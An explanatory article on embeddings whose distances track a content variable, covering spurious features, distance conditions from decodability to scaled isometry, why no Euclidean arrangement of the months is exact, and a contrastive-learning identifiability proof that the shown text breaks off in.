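# Embeddings whose distances track the underlying content: definition, tests, and effect on spurious features

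## What are content variables, embeddings and spurious features?

A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. The vector at the network's output or at an inner layer is the input's embedding. Distances between embeddings may or may not match distances in the underlying content. A metric embedding is one whose distances equal those in the content, up to a single scale factor and a stated error. For example, if the content is the month a sentence is about and distance is counted in months, a metric embedding places sentences about March nearer to sentences about April than to sentences about September, and about half as far from April as from May.

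Networks often rely on features that happen to predict the right answer in the training data but stop predicting it later. Part of the interest in embeddings that closely follow the content is the hope that they will reduce this reliance. Psychologists, statisticians and people who study the insides of neural networks have each arrived at some part of the subject, usually under a different name.

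### From an input to a vector

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Learning*, describe how a word becomes a vector. In a vocabulary of D words, the j-th word is represented by a column x of D numbers, with a 1 in the j-th place and zeros elsewhere. The network multiplies this column by a matrix W with d rows and D columns. The product h = Wx is the j-th column of W, so each word has its own d numbers, which are learned in training. At this stage, the word "May" has the same vector whether it means the month or a person's name.

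Later layers change that. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, an attention layer brings in information from the other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token's vector separately. As described in Işık's lecture slides, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition* (2026), the MLP multiplies the vector x by a matrix, adds a fixed offset, and applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It then multiplies the result by a second matrix, adds a second offset, and adds the result to x. In Işık's example, the first matrix detects "Michael", "Jordan" and the two together, and the second adds a vector that represents playing basketball.

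A layer's activations at a token are the numbers it produces for that token. A sentence therefore has many embeddings inside one model, one for each layer and token. Some companies also sell models that return one vector for a whole text; an OpenAI model of this kind returns 3,072 numbers. The head is the part of a network that turns an embedding into a prediction.

### Content, nuisance and spurious features

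A content variable is the property of the input that a task is about, while nuisance variables are properties that should not affect the answer. For example, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists sixteen sentence templates for words about time, including "The report is due in" and "The contract ends in". Completing each template with each of the twelve months would give 192 sentences, and printing each sentence in two fonts would give 384 images. If the task is to name the month in each image, the month is the content variable, and phrasing and font are nuisance variables.

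The images alone don't determine which variable is the content and which is a nuisance. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) define a task as the factor of variation that matters to us at deployment, and they stress that people define tasks rather than find them in the data. For a typographer who wants to sort the same 384 images by font, the font is the content and the month is a nuisance.

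A nuisance variable does harm when it correlates with the label, the correct answer attached to each training example. Suppose a firm wants to sort scanned notices by the half of the year they mention. It trains a network on last year's notices, but it changed its typeface on 1 July of that year. Every notice about January to June is in the old type, and every notice about July to December is in the new. Reading the month and looking at the typeface both classify every training notice correctly, so training the network to reduce its prediction errors does not distinguish between the two rules. Testing on other notices from last year would not reveal the difference, because they show the same correlation. This year all the notices are in the new type, so the typeface rule assigns them all to the second half of the year and misclassifies every notice about January to June. The typeface is a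 spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not after conditions change.

In an example from Mucsányi and colleagues, a classifier for cars can use the body of the car, which is a robust cue, or a highway in the background, which is a spurious one. They write that nothing in ordinary training stops a model from using only the highway. Its accuracy on new pictures can then fall arbitrarily low, depending on how well highways still predict cars. Even if the typeface matched the half-year in only 95% of notices, a network could reduce its errors by using the typeface wherever a smudge hid the month. Plain text has no typeface, but phrasing can play the same part. In many countries festivals cluster in summer, so the words "The festival is held in" are evidence about the month.

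### Measuring distance

Two ways of comparing vectors recur throughout this work. The Euclidean distance between u and v is the length of the straight line between them:

‖u − v‖ = √((u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + …)

Cosine similarity ignores length and depends only on the angle between the vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For u = (1, 0) and v = (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8 and the Euclidean distance is about 0.63. Doubling v leaves the cosine at 0.8 but increases the distance to about 1.34. If all vectors have length 1, as those from many embedding models do, each measure can be computed from the other, since ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v).

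A metric is a distance function in the mathematical sense. It assigns a number d(x, y) to every pair of elements of a set, and it obeys these axioms for all x, y and z:

- d(x, y) ≥ 0, and d(x, y) = 0 only if x and y are the same element
- d(x, y) = d(y, x)
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality

Euclidean distance is a metric, but the popular "cosine distance", 1 − cos(u, v), is not, because it violates the triangle inequality. For example, if three vectors of length 1 lie in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the cosine distance is 0.5 between each neighbouring pair but 1.5 between the outer two, which is more than 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The angle between vectors of length 1 is a metric.

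A set with a metric is a metric space, and the values of a content variable can form one. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a metric space. Years lie on a line, with d(x, y) = |x − y|, so 1914 and 1939 are 25 apart. Months, numbered 1 to 12, lie on a circle, with d(x, y) = min(|x − y|, 12 − |x − y|), so December is 1 from January and no two months are more than 6 apart. The formula for years would put December and January 11 apart. Kinds of animals fit a tree, where the distance between two kinds is the number of branches on the path between them. Spaniel and poodle are 2 apart, because the path goes up to dog and back down. Spaniel and Siamese are 4 apart, because the path goes through dog, mammal and cat.

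The content metric is the distance between values of a content variable, and somebody has to choose it. For a person who cares about the weather, April might be close to October. Placing the months on a circle has some independent support, though. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them.

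The circle also appears inside language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave models 144 prompts of the form "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is", covering every month and every interval from 1 to 12. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a cloud of points varies most, to the activations on the month's token. The months formed a ring in the top two directions at many layers of the openly available models Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. GPT-2, an older model, also has circular representations but gets only trivial accuracy on the task.

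A model can represent months as a ring in its activations and still calculate with them in another way. Engels and colleagues took their results as evidence that such circles are the basic unit of computation for some problems. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), however, Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition, computing 6 + 8 = 14 with the same 28 neurons that it uses for weekdays, hours and plain sums. Later layers then convert 14 into February and back into the circular form.

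### Directions, superposition and probes

Most research on the inside of language models starts from the linear representation hypothesis. In the wording of *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of associated vectors. Simple cases are features that are either present or absent, such as floppy ears in a picture or Arabic as the language of a query. A month is harder to fit in, since it has twelve values in a ring. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, a researcher at that AI company, pulled apart two claims that earlier definitions had run together. One is that every feature is a single direction. The other is that features add up when they occur together and scale with their intensity. He thought the second much the deeper, and it leaves room for rings. Modell and colleagues write this wider version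 as

Ψ(x) = Σ ρ_f(x) v_f(x)

where Ψ(x) is the embedding of input x, the sum runs over the features f in x, ρ_f(x) is the strength of a feature, and v_f(x) is a vector of length 1 that moves within the feature's own subspace as its value changes. The hypothesis remains a hypothesis. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) described it as common but not known to be true. The best evidence the team could then cite came from a network trained on the board game Othello, where the hypothesis had predicted something that the results so far contradicted, and further work bore the prediction out.

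Superposition is an explanation of how a layer could hold more features than it has dimensions. If each neuron were its own feature, all feature vectors would be at right angles to each other, but Bau Lab's teaching page *Geometry of Distributed Representations* notes that in practice they are not. For example, if five feature vectors are spread evenly in a plane, 72 degrees apart, reading off one feature also picks up 0.31 of the strength of each neighbour. This interference is a problem only when both features are active together, which seldom happens if most features are absent from most inputs. The interference is also smaller in a space of thousands of dimensions, where very many directions can be almost at right angles.

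If the month and the phrasing occupy subspaces at right angles, the squared distance between two sentences is the squared distance between their month parts plus the squared distance between their phrasing parts. Two sentences about March in different words may therefore be further apart than a March sentence and an April sentence in otherwise the same words. Researchers have to isolate the part they want to measure, for example by averaging. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) constructs the vector for each concept from 72 contrasting prompts, taking the mean of the activations where the text expresses the concept and subtracting the mean where it does not. Averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to single sentences.

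A linear probe is a linear model trained to read a variable from embeddings. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Probes can recover the latitude and longitude of cities from language models. For a ring of months, a probe needs two outputs, the horizontal and vertical positions on the circle, because the month's number jumps from 12 back to 1. Superposition helps explain why probes work, since low interference lets a regression pick out one feature among many. But a successful probe is weak evidence that distances between embeddings track the content. Squashing the ring a hundredfold along the axis from April to October would make those two months nearly coincide, yet without noise a probe could still recover every month exactly by giving that axis a hundred times the weight.

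### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists had a practical reason to think about such distances, because they could ask people how similar two things are but could not look at the mental representations. Multidimensional scaling turns the answers into a map by placing each item at a point so that similar items lie close together. *The psychophysical dimensions of similarity among random shapes* traces the technique to work by Richardson and theorems by Young and Householder, all from 1938, with breakthroughs by Shepard in 1962 and Kruskal in 1964. Xie and colleagues give a version that starts from observations x₁, x₂, … and looks for vectors h₁, h₂, … that minimise the sum, over all pairs, of (‖h_i − h_j‖ − ‖x_i − x_j‖)². If the sum is zero, the map is an isometry, meaning that it preserves every distance exactly.

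Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued in 1970 that the mental representation of a square need not be square. It only has to be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. They called this second-order isomorphism, meaning that the relations among representations match the relations among the things they represent. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler et al., 2025) describes methods that compare two sets of relations over the same objects, for example by correlating people's similarity judgments with the number of features the objects share. A metric embedding meets a stricter demand, since it must get the sizes of the distances right as well as their order.

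Cowley and colleagues looked for second-order isomorphism in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using two groups of items: water words, such as "icy water" and "boiling water", and Celsius temperatures. They took the step from each colder item to each warmer one, measured how similar the steps were to one another within each group, and compared the two patterns. The rank correlation was 0.62, against an average of 0.31 when they shuffled the labels, which suggests that the groups shared an arrangement. But matching steps in the two groups had a mean cosine of 0.07, so there was hardly any common "warmer" direction.

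The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors based a theory of concepts on the same geometry in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). He proposed that people represent qualities along dimensions such as hue and brightness, and that things are less similar the farther apart they are in the resulting space. He also proposed that a natural property like "red" is a convex region, which means that anything between two reds is also red.

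In Anthropic's 2023 updates, Olah and Josh Batson described a toy neural network whose features sit around a circle. Each input activates the features near a random angle, and a length scale sets how near they must be. A shorter scale requires the network to preserve finer differences in angle. They reported that the circle tended to break up into discrete units, but warned that the results were extremely preliminary and that the break-up at the shortest scale might be a failure of training. A year later, Olah wrote that he suspected a network may bend a feature's manifold, the curve or surface on which the feature lies, through more dimensions than its shape requires "in order to achieve a given distance metric". If so, what looks like noise beyond the first few principal components might be essential to the geometry.

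The months in Mistral 7B, for example, form a ring that looks like a circle when plotted in two dimensions. When Modell and colleagues plotted it in three, the ring also curved up and down along the third dimension. Cowley and colleagues hypothesize that such bending may occur because each group of concepts has to stay comparable with several others at once, and no flat arrangement allows all of those comparisons.

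## When does embedding distance count as tracking a content variable?

The ring of months in Mistral 7B bends through a third dimension, and whether it tracks the calendar depends on how strict a condition we use. A weak condition requires only that the month can be recovered from the vector. A much stronger one requires that the straight-line distance between two vectors give the number of months between them, and several conditions lie in between. In the table, φ(z) is the vector that represents the value z of a content variable, d is the content metric, and c and m are positive constants.

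| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Decodability | some function r gives r(φ(z)) = z |
| Homeomorphism | φ is one-to-one, and φ and its inverse are both continuous |
| Preserved order of distances | if d(a, b) < d(p, q), then ‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖ < ‖φ(p) − φ(q)‖ |
| Local isometry | φ is a homeomorphism, and ‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖ / d(a, b) approaches the same c everywhere as d(a, b) approaches 0 |
| Distortion of at most K | m·d(a, b) ≤ ‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖ ≤ K·m·d(a, b) |
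| Scaled isometry | ‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖ = c·d(a, b) |

A metric embedding meets the last condition up to a stated error. The last condition implies all the others, but among the middle conditions, a map can meet a later one and fail an earlier one.

### What each condition adds

Being able to decode a variable from a layer doesn't constrain how far apart the layer places the variable's values. Suppose a layer represents the twelve months as one-hot vectors. A linear probe can then read the month without error, but any two months are √2 apart, so December is as far from January as from June.

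A variable can be recoverable from the vectors even when nearby values don't have nearby vectors. If a network stores the date as a single number that runs from 0 at the start of the year to 365 at the end, anyone can recover the date from it. But at midnight on New Year's Eve, the number drops from 365 to 0 while the date barely changes. A homeomorphism between values and vectors rules out such jumps. Modell and colleagues assume one in their Hypothesis 1, "continuous correspondence": values and vectors of length 1 match one to one, and the vector changes continuously with the value. They also assume that the set of values is compact (roughly, closed and bounded), which makes the inverse continuous too. The vectors then trace a curve if the variable lies on an interval, or a loop if it lies on a circle. The hypothesis is more restrictive for a continuous variable such as the date than for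 the twelve months alone, where it requires only twelve distinct vectors.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell et al., 2026) requires only this condition. It defines a concept as a topological space, which has a notion of continuity but no distances, so a curve can bend and stretch freely and still meet the condition. Bending can make more information available to a linear probe. On a straight timeline, a linear probe can read the year but cannot pick out the middle of the century, because a linear function of the year only rises or only falls. If the timeline bends so that a second coordinate follows the square of the year, a linear probe can do both. Modell and colleagues suggest that networks may learn curved manifolds for this reason.

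Stretching can change the order of distances. In GPT-2, Modell and colleagues found that the years of the twentieth century fit the scale log(2019 − year) much better than an even one. This scale keeps the years in sequence, and the mapping between years and their positions on it is continuous in both directions. But 1900 and 1910 are 0.09 apart on this scale, while 1990 and 1999 are 0.37 apart, even though the second interval is a year shorter.

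If an embedding preserves the order of distances, we can tell which of two pairs is closer in content. Cowley and colleagues rely only on this order, because cosine distance departs from semantic distance for concepts that are far apart but still ranks the pairs correctly. However, the order can be correct even when the distances are heavily distorted. For example, six binary digits can represent the months so that one digit changes at each step. January is 000000, February 100000, March 110000, and so on up to July, 111111, after which the ones turn back to zeros from the left. Months that are k apart differ in k digits, so their straight-line distance is √k, and the ranking of all pairs is correct.

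This code has no consistent scale for short steps. Splitting each digit into 30 smaller ones, each of size √(1/30), gives single days their own vectors and keeps the distances between months the same. Neighbouring days are then 0.18 apart. The path through the 30 days of a month is about 5.5 units long, although its ends are only 1 unit apart, and an hourly path would be longer still. Making the code finer therefore preserves order but doesn't bring the code closer to a local isometry.

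A local isometry can bend but not stretch, like a tape measure. Suppose a timeline from 1900 to 1999 bends until its two ends are as close as neighbouring years. The ratio of embedding distance to content distance is about 1 for neighbouring years but 1/99 for the two ends, so the distortion is at least 99. The bend also changes the order of distances. Gentle bending distorts distances much less. According to *Curves of Finite Total Curvature*, if a curve's direction turns through a total angle α of less than 180 degrees, the length along the curve is at most 1/cos(α/2) times the straight-line distance between its ends. This factor is about 1.15 for a turn of 60 degrees and 2 for a turn of 120 degrees.

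A bound on distortion lets the scale vary from place to place but limits how much. On the logarithmic scale for years, 1998 and 1999 are 5.8 times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. These are the largest and smallest gaps between consecutive years, so the distortion is 5.8. Years at equal intervals on a straight line have a distortion of 1, which is equivalent to being a scaled isometry.

### From short steps to whole paths

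The second hypothesis of Modell and colleagues concerns only values that are close together. For some small distance ε, and for all z and z′ with d(z, z′) ≤ ε, they assume that

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d(z, z′)²)

where g has continuous second derivatives and g′(0) < 0, so that similarity falls as the values begin to move apart. Apart from this, g can be any function. Their Theorem 1 then concerns a path through the values, such as the days from 1 March to 1 May, and the matching path through the vectors. If the first path has length L(η) and the second has length L(γ), then

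L(γ) = √(−2g′(0)) · L(η)

Path lengths on the manifold therefore equal path lengths in the content up to one constant, and shortest paths correspond to shortest paths.

The proof starts from the relation between cosine and straight-line distance for vectors of length 1. Since g(0) = 1,

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)·d²

and a short step of size d in the content becomes a step of about √(−2g′(0))·d in the embedding. The error in this approximation is at most a constant times d². Cutting a path of length L into n equal steps gives an error of at most a constant times (L/n)² for each step, and a constant times L²/n for all n steps together. As n grows, this total goes to zero, and the sum of the short steps approaches the true length.

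Dates placed on a circle of radius 1 provide a simple check. If d is the number of months between two dates, the angle between them is πd/6. With s = d², this gives g(s) = cos(π√s/6) and g′(0) = −π²/72. The constant is therefore √(π²/36) = π/6, or about 0.524 per month. Over twelve months this adds up to 2π, which is the circle's circumference.

Hypothesis 2 is demanding because it requires the same g to hold everywhere. GPT-2's representations of years don't meet this requirement under the ordinary distance |x − y|, because a one-year step is longer near 1999 than near 1900. The theorem also doesn't cover variables with discrete values, such as kinds of animals arranged in a tree, because no continuous path leads from one value to another.

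A local isometry means little unless researchers choose the content metric before looking at the embeddings. If they instead define the distance between two values as the length of curve between their vectors, any smooth curve that does not meet itself is locally isometric to an interval. Modell and colleagues first proposed |x − y| for the years, found evidence against it, and then tried the logarithmic distance, using 2019 because OpenAI released GPT-2 that year. The resulting close fit is weaker evidence than the same fit to a distance chosen in advance, though it is plausible that a model separates recent years more finely.

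### Why no arrangement of the months is exact

The twelve months at equal intervals on a circle of radius 1 give these distances:

| Months apart | Length along the circle | Straight-line distance | Straight-line distance per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.524 | 0.518 | 0.518 |
| 2 | 1.047 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 1.571 | 1.414 | 0.471 |
| 4 | 2.094 | 1.732 | 0.433 |
| 5 | 2.618 | 1.932 | 0.386 |
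| 6 | 3.142 | 2.000 | 0.333 |

The distances are in the correct order, and for neighbouring months the straight line is only about 1% shorter than the arc. But the straight-line distance per month shrinks as the interval grows, from 0.518 for neighbouring months to 0.333 for months six apart. The distortion is the ratio of these two values, about 1.55, so the ring is not a scaled isometry.

No other arrangement works either. Suppose the straight-line distances between the vectors for January, April, July and October were exactly proportional to the number of months between them. With one month as the unit of distance, January and July would be 6 apart and April would be 3 from each. In Euclidean space, this is possible only if April is at the midpoint of the segment from January to July. October is also 3 from each, so it must be at the same midpoint. April and October would then have the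 same vector, although they should be 6 apart. This argument holds in any number of dimensions, so even a layer with thousands of dimensions can't have these distances.

The same four months also show how large the failure must be. For any vectors j, a, u and o, multiplying out the squares confirms that

‖j − a‖² + ‖a − u‖² + ‖u − o‖² + ‖o − j‖² − ‖j − u‖² − ‖a − o‖² = ‖j − a + u − o‖²

The right-hand side cannot be negative, so the squared lengths of the four sides add up to at least as much as those of the two diagonals. Each side spans 3 months and each diagonal spans 6. Let s be the largest distance per month among the sides, and t the smallest among the diagonals. Then 4 × 9s² ≥ 2 × 36t², so s/t is at least √2. Every embedding of the months therefore has a distortion of at least √2, or about 1.41.

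The mathematician Mikhail Gromov found a sharper result for whole loops. According to *On Distortion and Thickness of Knots*, every closed curve of finite length has two points for which the length along the curve is at least π/2, or about 1.57, times the straight-line distance, and only a round circle has no pair with a higher ratio. The extra bending of the ring in Mistral 7B therefore cannot bring the worst-case straight-line distance closer to the length along the loop than it would be on a round circle.

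The obstacle is straight-line distance. Length along the circle is exactly proportional to the number of months, and so is the angle between two vectors if the circle is centred on the origin. With the six-digit code, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates equals the number of months. Anyone who claims that distances match the content therefore has to specify which distance they mean.

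The choice of distance can matter a great deal in a real model. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as how old Bob is if Alice is 7 and Bob is 5 years older. They fitted one curve to the average activations for each answer and another to the average output probabilities. Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.999 with distances along the output curve, while straight-line distances between the activations had a correlation of only 0.36. Both curves come from the model, so this is evidence of a scaled isometry between its representations and its behaviour. Testing whether the distances track age in years would require a separate comparison.

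The straight line also passes through regions where the model's activations do not normally lie. If the months form a ring, the midpoint of the straight line from January to July is the ring's centre, which represents no month. When Wurgaft and colleagues replaced activations with points along such straight lines, probability jumped between answers that were not neighbours, and sometimes went to unrelated words. When they used points along the curve instead, probability shifted through the intermediate answers in order.

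### Distance between inputs and distance in content

So far φ has mapped a month to a vector, but a network receives sentences or images. The content distance between two inputs x and x′ is the distance between their values of the content variable z, d(z(x), z(x′)). This distance is a pseudometric, which, unlike a metric, allows different inputs to be at distance zero. For example, "The report is due in March" and "The contract ends in March" are at distance zero because they have the same month. Grouping all inputs at distance zero into a single class gives a metric on the classes, since the distance between two classes does not depend on which members are chosen.

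*PAMD* (Roh, Bae and Choi, 2026) uses this construction for agents that learn to act from images. Its target distance compares the rewards and later situations that two images lead to, so images that differ only in ways that affect neither are at distance zero. A good encoder, the network that produces the embedding, should then give all images in a zero-distance class nearly the same vector and keep different classes apart.

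Many distance-preserving methods preserve a distance other than distance in the content variable. The two March sentences are three word edits apart but name the same month, while "The report is due in March" and "The report is due in April" are one edit apart but name different months. Similarly, an embedding that preserved pixel distances between the scanned notices would also preserve differences in typeface.

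The two kinds of distance meet in work on uncertainty. A classifier's confidence normally depends on how far an embedding lies from the boundaries between classes, so a classifier can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, wanted confidence to fall as inputs move away from the training data. Their method, SNGP, replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. This works only if the earlier layers keep unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones. The paper therefore asks that, for an embedding h and a distance d_X between inputs,

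L₁·d_X(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂·d_X(x, x′)

This is a distortion of at most L₂/L₁.

SNGP tries to meet this condition with residual blocks, which compute x + g(x). If g changes by at most α times as much as x, with α less than 1, each block multiplies the distance between two inputs by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. Over n blocks of equal width, the distortion is at most ((1 + α)/(1 − α))ⁿ. For twelve blocks, this bound is about 11 when α is 0.1 and more than 500,000 when α is 0.5, so the guarantee can be very loose.

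Liu and colleagues intend d_X to measure semantic distance, which for sentences they contrast with token edit distance. But SNGP controls α by limiting the spectral norm of each weight matrix, and the resulting bound is in terms of Euclidean distances between the vectors that enter the blocks. The bound does not distinguish differences in typeface from differences in month. Whether the preserved distance is semantic therefore depends on whether distances between the incoming vectors are already semantic.

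The aims also differ. Liu and colleagues want to prevent feature collapse, in which a network maps distinct inputs to the same vector. A metric embedding of the month, however, must map two March notices in different typefaces to the same vector. If the firm adopts a third typeface, a system that reports its uncertainty might well become less confident, while a system that only names the month should work as before. Liu and colleagues do not require strict distance preservation. They consider it impossible where a network reduces the number of dimensions, and probably undesirable, because a very tight limit on g pushes each block towards copying its input.

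### Choosing distances and weights

As with the months, someone has to choose the content metric for colours. Ordering them by wavelength puts red and violet at opposite ends, while a colour wheel puts them next to each other. Sometimes evidence from outside the model supports a particular choice. Wurgaft and colleagues cite research in which people who got the current day of the week wrong most often named a neighbouring day, which supports arranging the weekdays in a ring.

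In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) choose a metric by comparing how well the same embeddings fit different hypothesized shapes. For reasoning about time, the method pointed to circles for some features and to lines or clusters for others. This comparison can reject a poor metric, but it only ranks the candidates that researchers include.

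An input usually has several content variables, and their distances need relative weights. One common way to combine two of them is

d² = w₁²·d₁² + w₂²·d₂²

Suppose the content variables are the month and year of an event, with d₁ measured in months around the circle and d₂ in years. If both weights are 1, March 1914 is at distance 1 from April 1914 and 25 from March 1939. An ice cream company cares much more about the season, so it might lower w₂ to 0.01. March 1939 is then at distance 0.25, closer than April 1914. The same embedding can therefore be a metric embedding for one set of weights and badly distorted for the other.

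The embedding has weights of its own. Modell writes it as a sum of one vector for each concept and a further vector for everything else, or "nuisance semantics":

Ψ(x) = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + … + η(ξ)

If the parts lie in subspaces at right angles, their squared distances add up as in the weighted formula, and the size of each part sets its weight. Otherwise, the sum also includes the cross term 2(φ₁(z₁) − φ₁(z₁′))·(φ₂(z₂) − φ₂(z₂′)). Suppose that changing the month and changing the year each move the vector by 1, at an angle of 60 degrees. Changing both moves it by 1.73 instead of 1.41. If one change goes in the opposite direction, the distance is 1. Distances can therefore be exact when only one variable changes but wrong when both do.

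Embedding distance also depends on the strength of each feature, written ρ in the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose one sentence is mainly about March, with strength 1, and another mentions March in passing, with strength 0.5. If the months lie on a circle of radius 1, the month parts of the two embeddings are 0.5 apart, which is nearly the distance between March and April at full strength. The two hypotheses and the theorem of Modell and colleagues avoid this problem because they apply only to the direction of a feature's vector.

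Researchers also have to choose how to measure distance between embeddings. Roh and colleagues warn against leaving this entirely to training, because an unconstrained second network that takes two embeddings and outputs a distance can learn to match the target distances while the embeddings stay poorly organised. Their distance function can vary from pair to pair but must have the form √((u − v)ᵀG(u − v)), where u and v are the embeddings and the matrix G gives some directions more weight than others.

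Euclidean distance weights every direction equally. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) examines a layer of Llama 3.1 8B with 4,096 dimensions. It argues that most directions in this layer have no effect on behaviour, and that a better distance would measure how far a step moves the model's output. For a small step δ, this "pullback" distance is ‖Jδ‖, where the matrix J holds the rates at which the outputs change with each coordinate. A step that leaves the output unchanged has length zero. The distance reflects the differences a network responds to, whether or not they belong to the content, so typeface would dominate it in a network that sorts notices by typeface.

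### One subspace or the whole embedding

Each condition in the ladder can apply to the whole embedding or to one part of it. For a scaled isometry, the two versions are

‖Ψ(x) − Ψ(x′)‖ = c·d(z(x), z(x′))

‖PΨ(x) − PΨ(x′)‖ = c·d(z(x), z(x′))

where P projects the embedding onto a chosen subspace. The first version leaves no room for phrasing or typeface, because all inputs about March must have the same vector. The second allows any amount of other information outside the subspace.

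Most findings about language models concern the second version. Modell and colleagues report that they generally had to project the embeddings onto a few dimensions before they plausibly matched a simple metric. They doubt that the remaining dimensions are mostly noise, since these often show clear structure, and suggest that similarity in meaning is much richer than distance around a colour wheel or a calendar. If so, distances in the whole embedding may track some content that nobody has yet written down as a metric.

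Without a limit on how researchers choose the subspace, the second version can rule out almost nothing. In the layer that gives each month its own coordinate, all months are equally far apart, so the distances don't favour the calendar order over any other. Yet projecting the twelve vectors onto a plane whose axes follow the cosine and sine of the month's angle places the months evenly around a circle of radius 0.41, in calendar order. That plane holds only 18% of the variance between the months. A plane that PCA finds without using the order of the months would be much better evidence.

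An embedding can also contain information that distances between whole embeddings barely reflect. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) compares embeddings from four models of the BERT family, an earlier generation of language models, on tests of linguistic knowledge. Closeness in the embedding space did not predict similar performance. In RoBERTa, one of the four, different ways of representing the same sentence gave vectors that were close together but performed very differently.

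The difference between the two versions is decisive for spurious features. A network can arrange the months in a perfect ring in two dimensions and encode the typeface in a third, and its head can classify every notice by typeface. If the whole embedding is an exact metric embedding of the month, notices with the same month have identical vectors, so the head cannot use the typeface. If the embedding is only accurate to within a stated error, the typeface may still move the vector by up to that amount, and a head with large weights could pick up even a small shift.

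## Why would training produce distances that match the underlying variables?

Training a network to sort notices by half of the year doesn't require it to space the months evenly. Its head only has to separate January–June from July–December, which it can do perfectly even if all notices from the same half-year have the same vector. Distances that match the content must therefore have another cause. Some training methods reach their lowest possible loss only when the embedding preserves distances. In other cases, the network learns a geometry already present in the training data.

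Proofs about training methods usually concern latent variables, the unobserved quantities that generate an input. These include both content and nuisance variables. Identifiability is a guarantee that training recovers the latent variables up to a stated class of transformations. Training on single, unrelated inputs can't provide this guarantee. If a quantity z generates the picture g(z), then w = z³ generates the same pictures through a generator that first takes the cube root. But z values of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to w values of 1, 8 and 27, so the pictures alone don't determine the spacing. The theorems below use pairs of related inputs to supply the missing information.

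### Learning from pairs

Contrastive learning trains an encoder f to give related inputs similar vectors and unrelated inputs different ones. For each input x, called the anchor, it needs a related input x⁺ (the positive) and M unrelated inputs x₁⁻, …, x_M⁻ (the negatives). Write s(x, x′) = exp(f(x)·f(x′)/τ), where τ is a positive constant. The widely used InfoNCE loss is the average of

−log [ s(x, x⁺) / (s(x, x⁺) + s(x, x₁⁻) + … + s(x, x_M⁻)) ]

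The fraction is the probability that the model picks the true partner from a set containing it and the negatives. For example, with one negative, τ = 0.5, and dot products of 0.9 for the positive and 0.1 for the negative, the probability is about 0.83 and the loss is about 0.18.

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that minimising this loss can recover the latent variables up to a rotation or reflection. They make these assumptions about the data:

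- Each input is x = g(z), where the latent z is a point on the unit sphere in N dimensions.
- The unknown function g is differentiable and never gives two latents the same input.
- The latents are spread uniformly over the sphere.
- The partner's latent z⁺ has a probability density proportional to exp(κ z·z⁺), so it tends to be near z, and the density falls off equally in all directions.
- The negatives are independent draws from the whole data distribution.

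They also make assumptions about the learner:

- The encoder is differentiable and outputs N-dimensional vectors of length √(τκ), a length that the network can learn.
- The encoder is flexible enough to match the distribution of partners exactly.
- The number of negatives tends to infinity, and training reaches the global minimum of the average loss over the data distribution.

With N = 2, the latents could be dates spaced evenly around the calendar circle, and each notice would have a partner from a nearby date.

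The proof follows the map h(z) = f(g(z)) from latents to embeddings, and has three steps. First, as the number of negatives grows, their average contribution to the denominator approaches an average over all inputs. Because the latents are uniform, this average is proportional to the constant C(z) that makes the following expression a probability density:

q(z⁺|z) = exp(h(z)·h(z⁺)/τ) / C(z)

Apart from constants, the loss is now the cross-entropy between the true density of partners, p, and the model's density, q. This cross-entropy is the average of −log q over true partners.

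Second, cross-entropy is lowest when q = p. Setting z⁺ = z makes both exponents equal to κ, so the two densities must have the same normalising constant. The exponents therefore agree for every pair:

h(z)·h(z⁺) = τκ z·z⁺

Expanding the squared distance gives ‖h(z) − h(z⁺)‖² = τκ‖z − z⁺‖², so the encoder is a scaled isometry that multiplies distances between latents by √(τκ).

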